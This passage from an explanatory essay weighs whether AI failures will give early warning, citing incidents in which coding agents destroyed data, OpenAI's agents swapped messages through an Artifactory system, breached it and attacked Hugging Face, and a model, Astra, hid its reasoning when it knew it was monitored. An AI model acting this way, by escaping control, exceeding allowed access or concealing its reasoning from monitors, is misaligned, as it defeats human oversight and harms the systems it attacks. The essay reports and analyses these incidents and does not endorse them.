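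1. **Failures start small.** The evidence so far mostly supports this. Coding agents have destroyed data, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company without injuring anyone. But the damage also depends on where people use a system, and a modest one that controls a power network could cause serious harm the first time it fails.
2. **People recognise the warning.** They sometimes do, as Anthropic did with its log. But OpenAI's agents had already used Artifactory, a system for storing software packages, to exchange messages in May 2026. In early July they compromised it and caused an outage, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days.
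3. **Later failures have similar causes.** The agents escaped in July through a different flaw in Artifactory, which nobody had known about. Repairing the earlier flaw would not have stopped them. The broader lesson, that agents would attack the system connecting them, would have applied to both.
4. **Companies act before they release something more powerful.** OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after it published its report on the attack. That does not prove that it ignored the lessons, since it may have applied some of them by then, but it left outsiders little time to respond.
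5. **Dangerous behaviour remains visible.** OpenAI disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew that someone was monitoring it, according to a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). If later models hide more, a fall in reported incidents could mean that people are missing them.

The first premise has the most support, but it does not help much if the fourth is false. Lessons need time to spread, and developers are releasing new models quickly. Astra launched seven weeks after OpenAI explained the file deletions. PocketOS lost its database nine months after Replit announced how it would keep agents away from live data.
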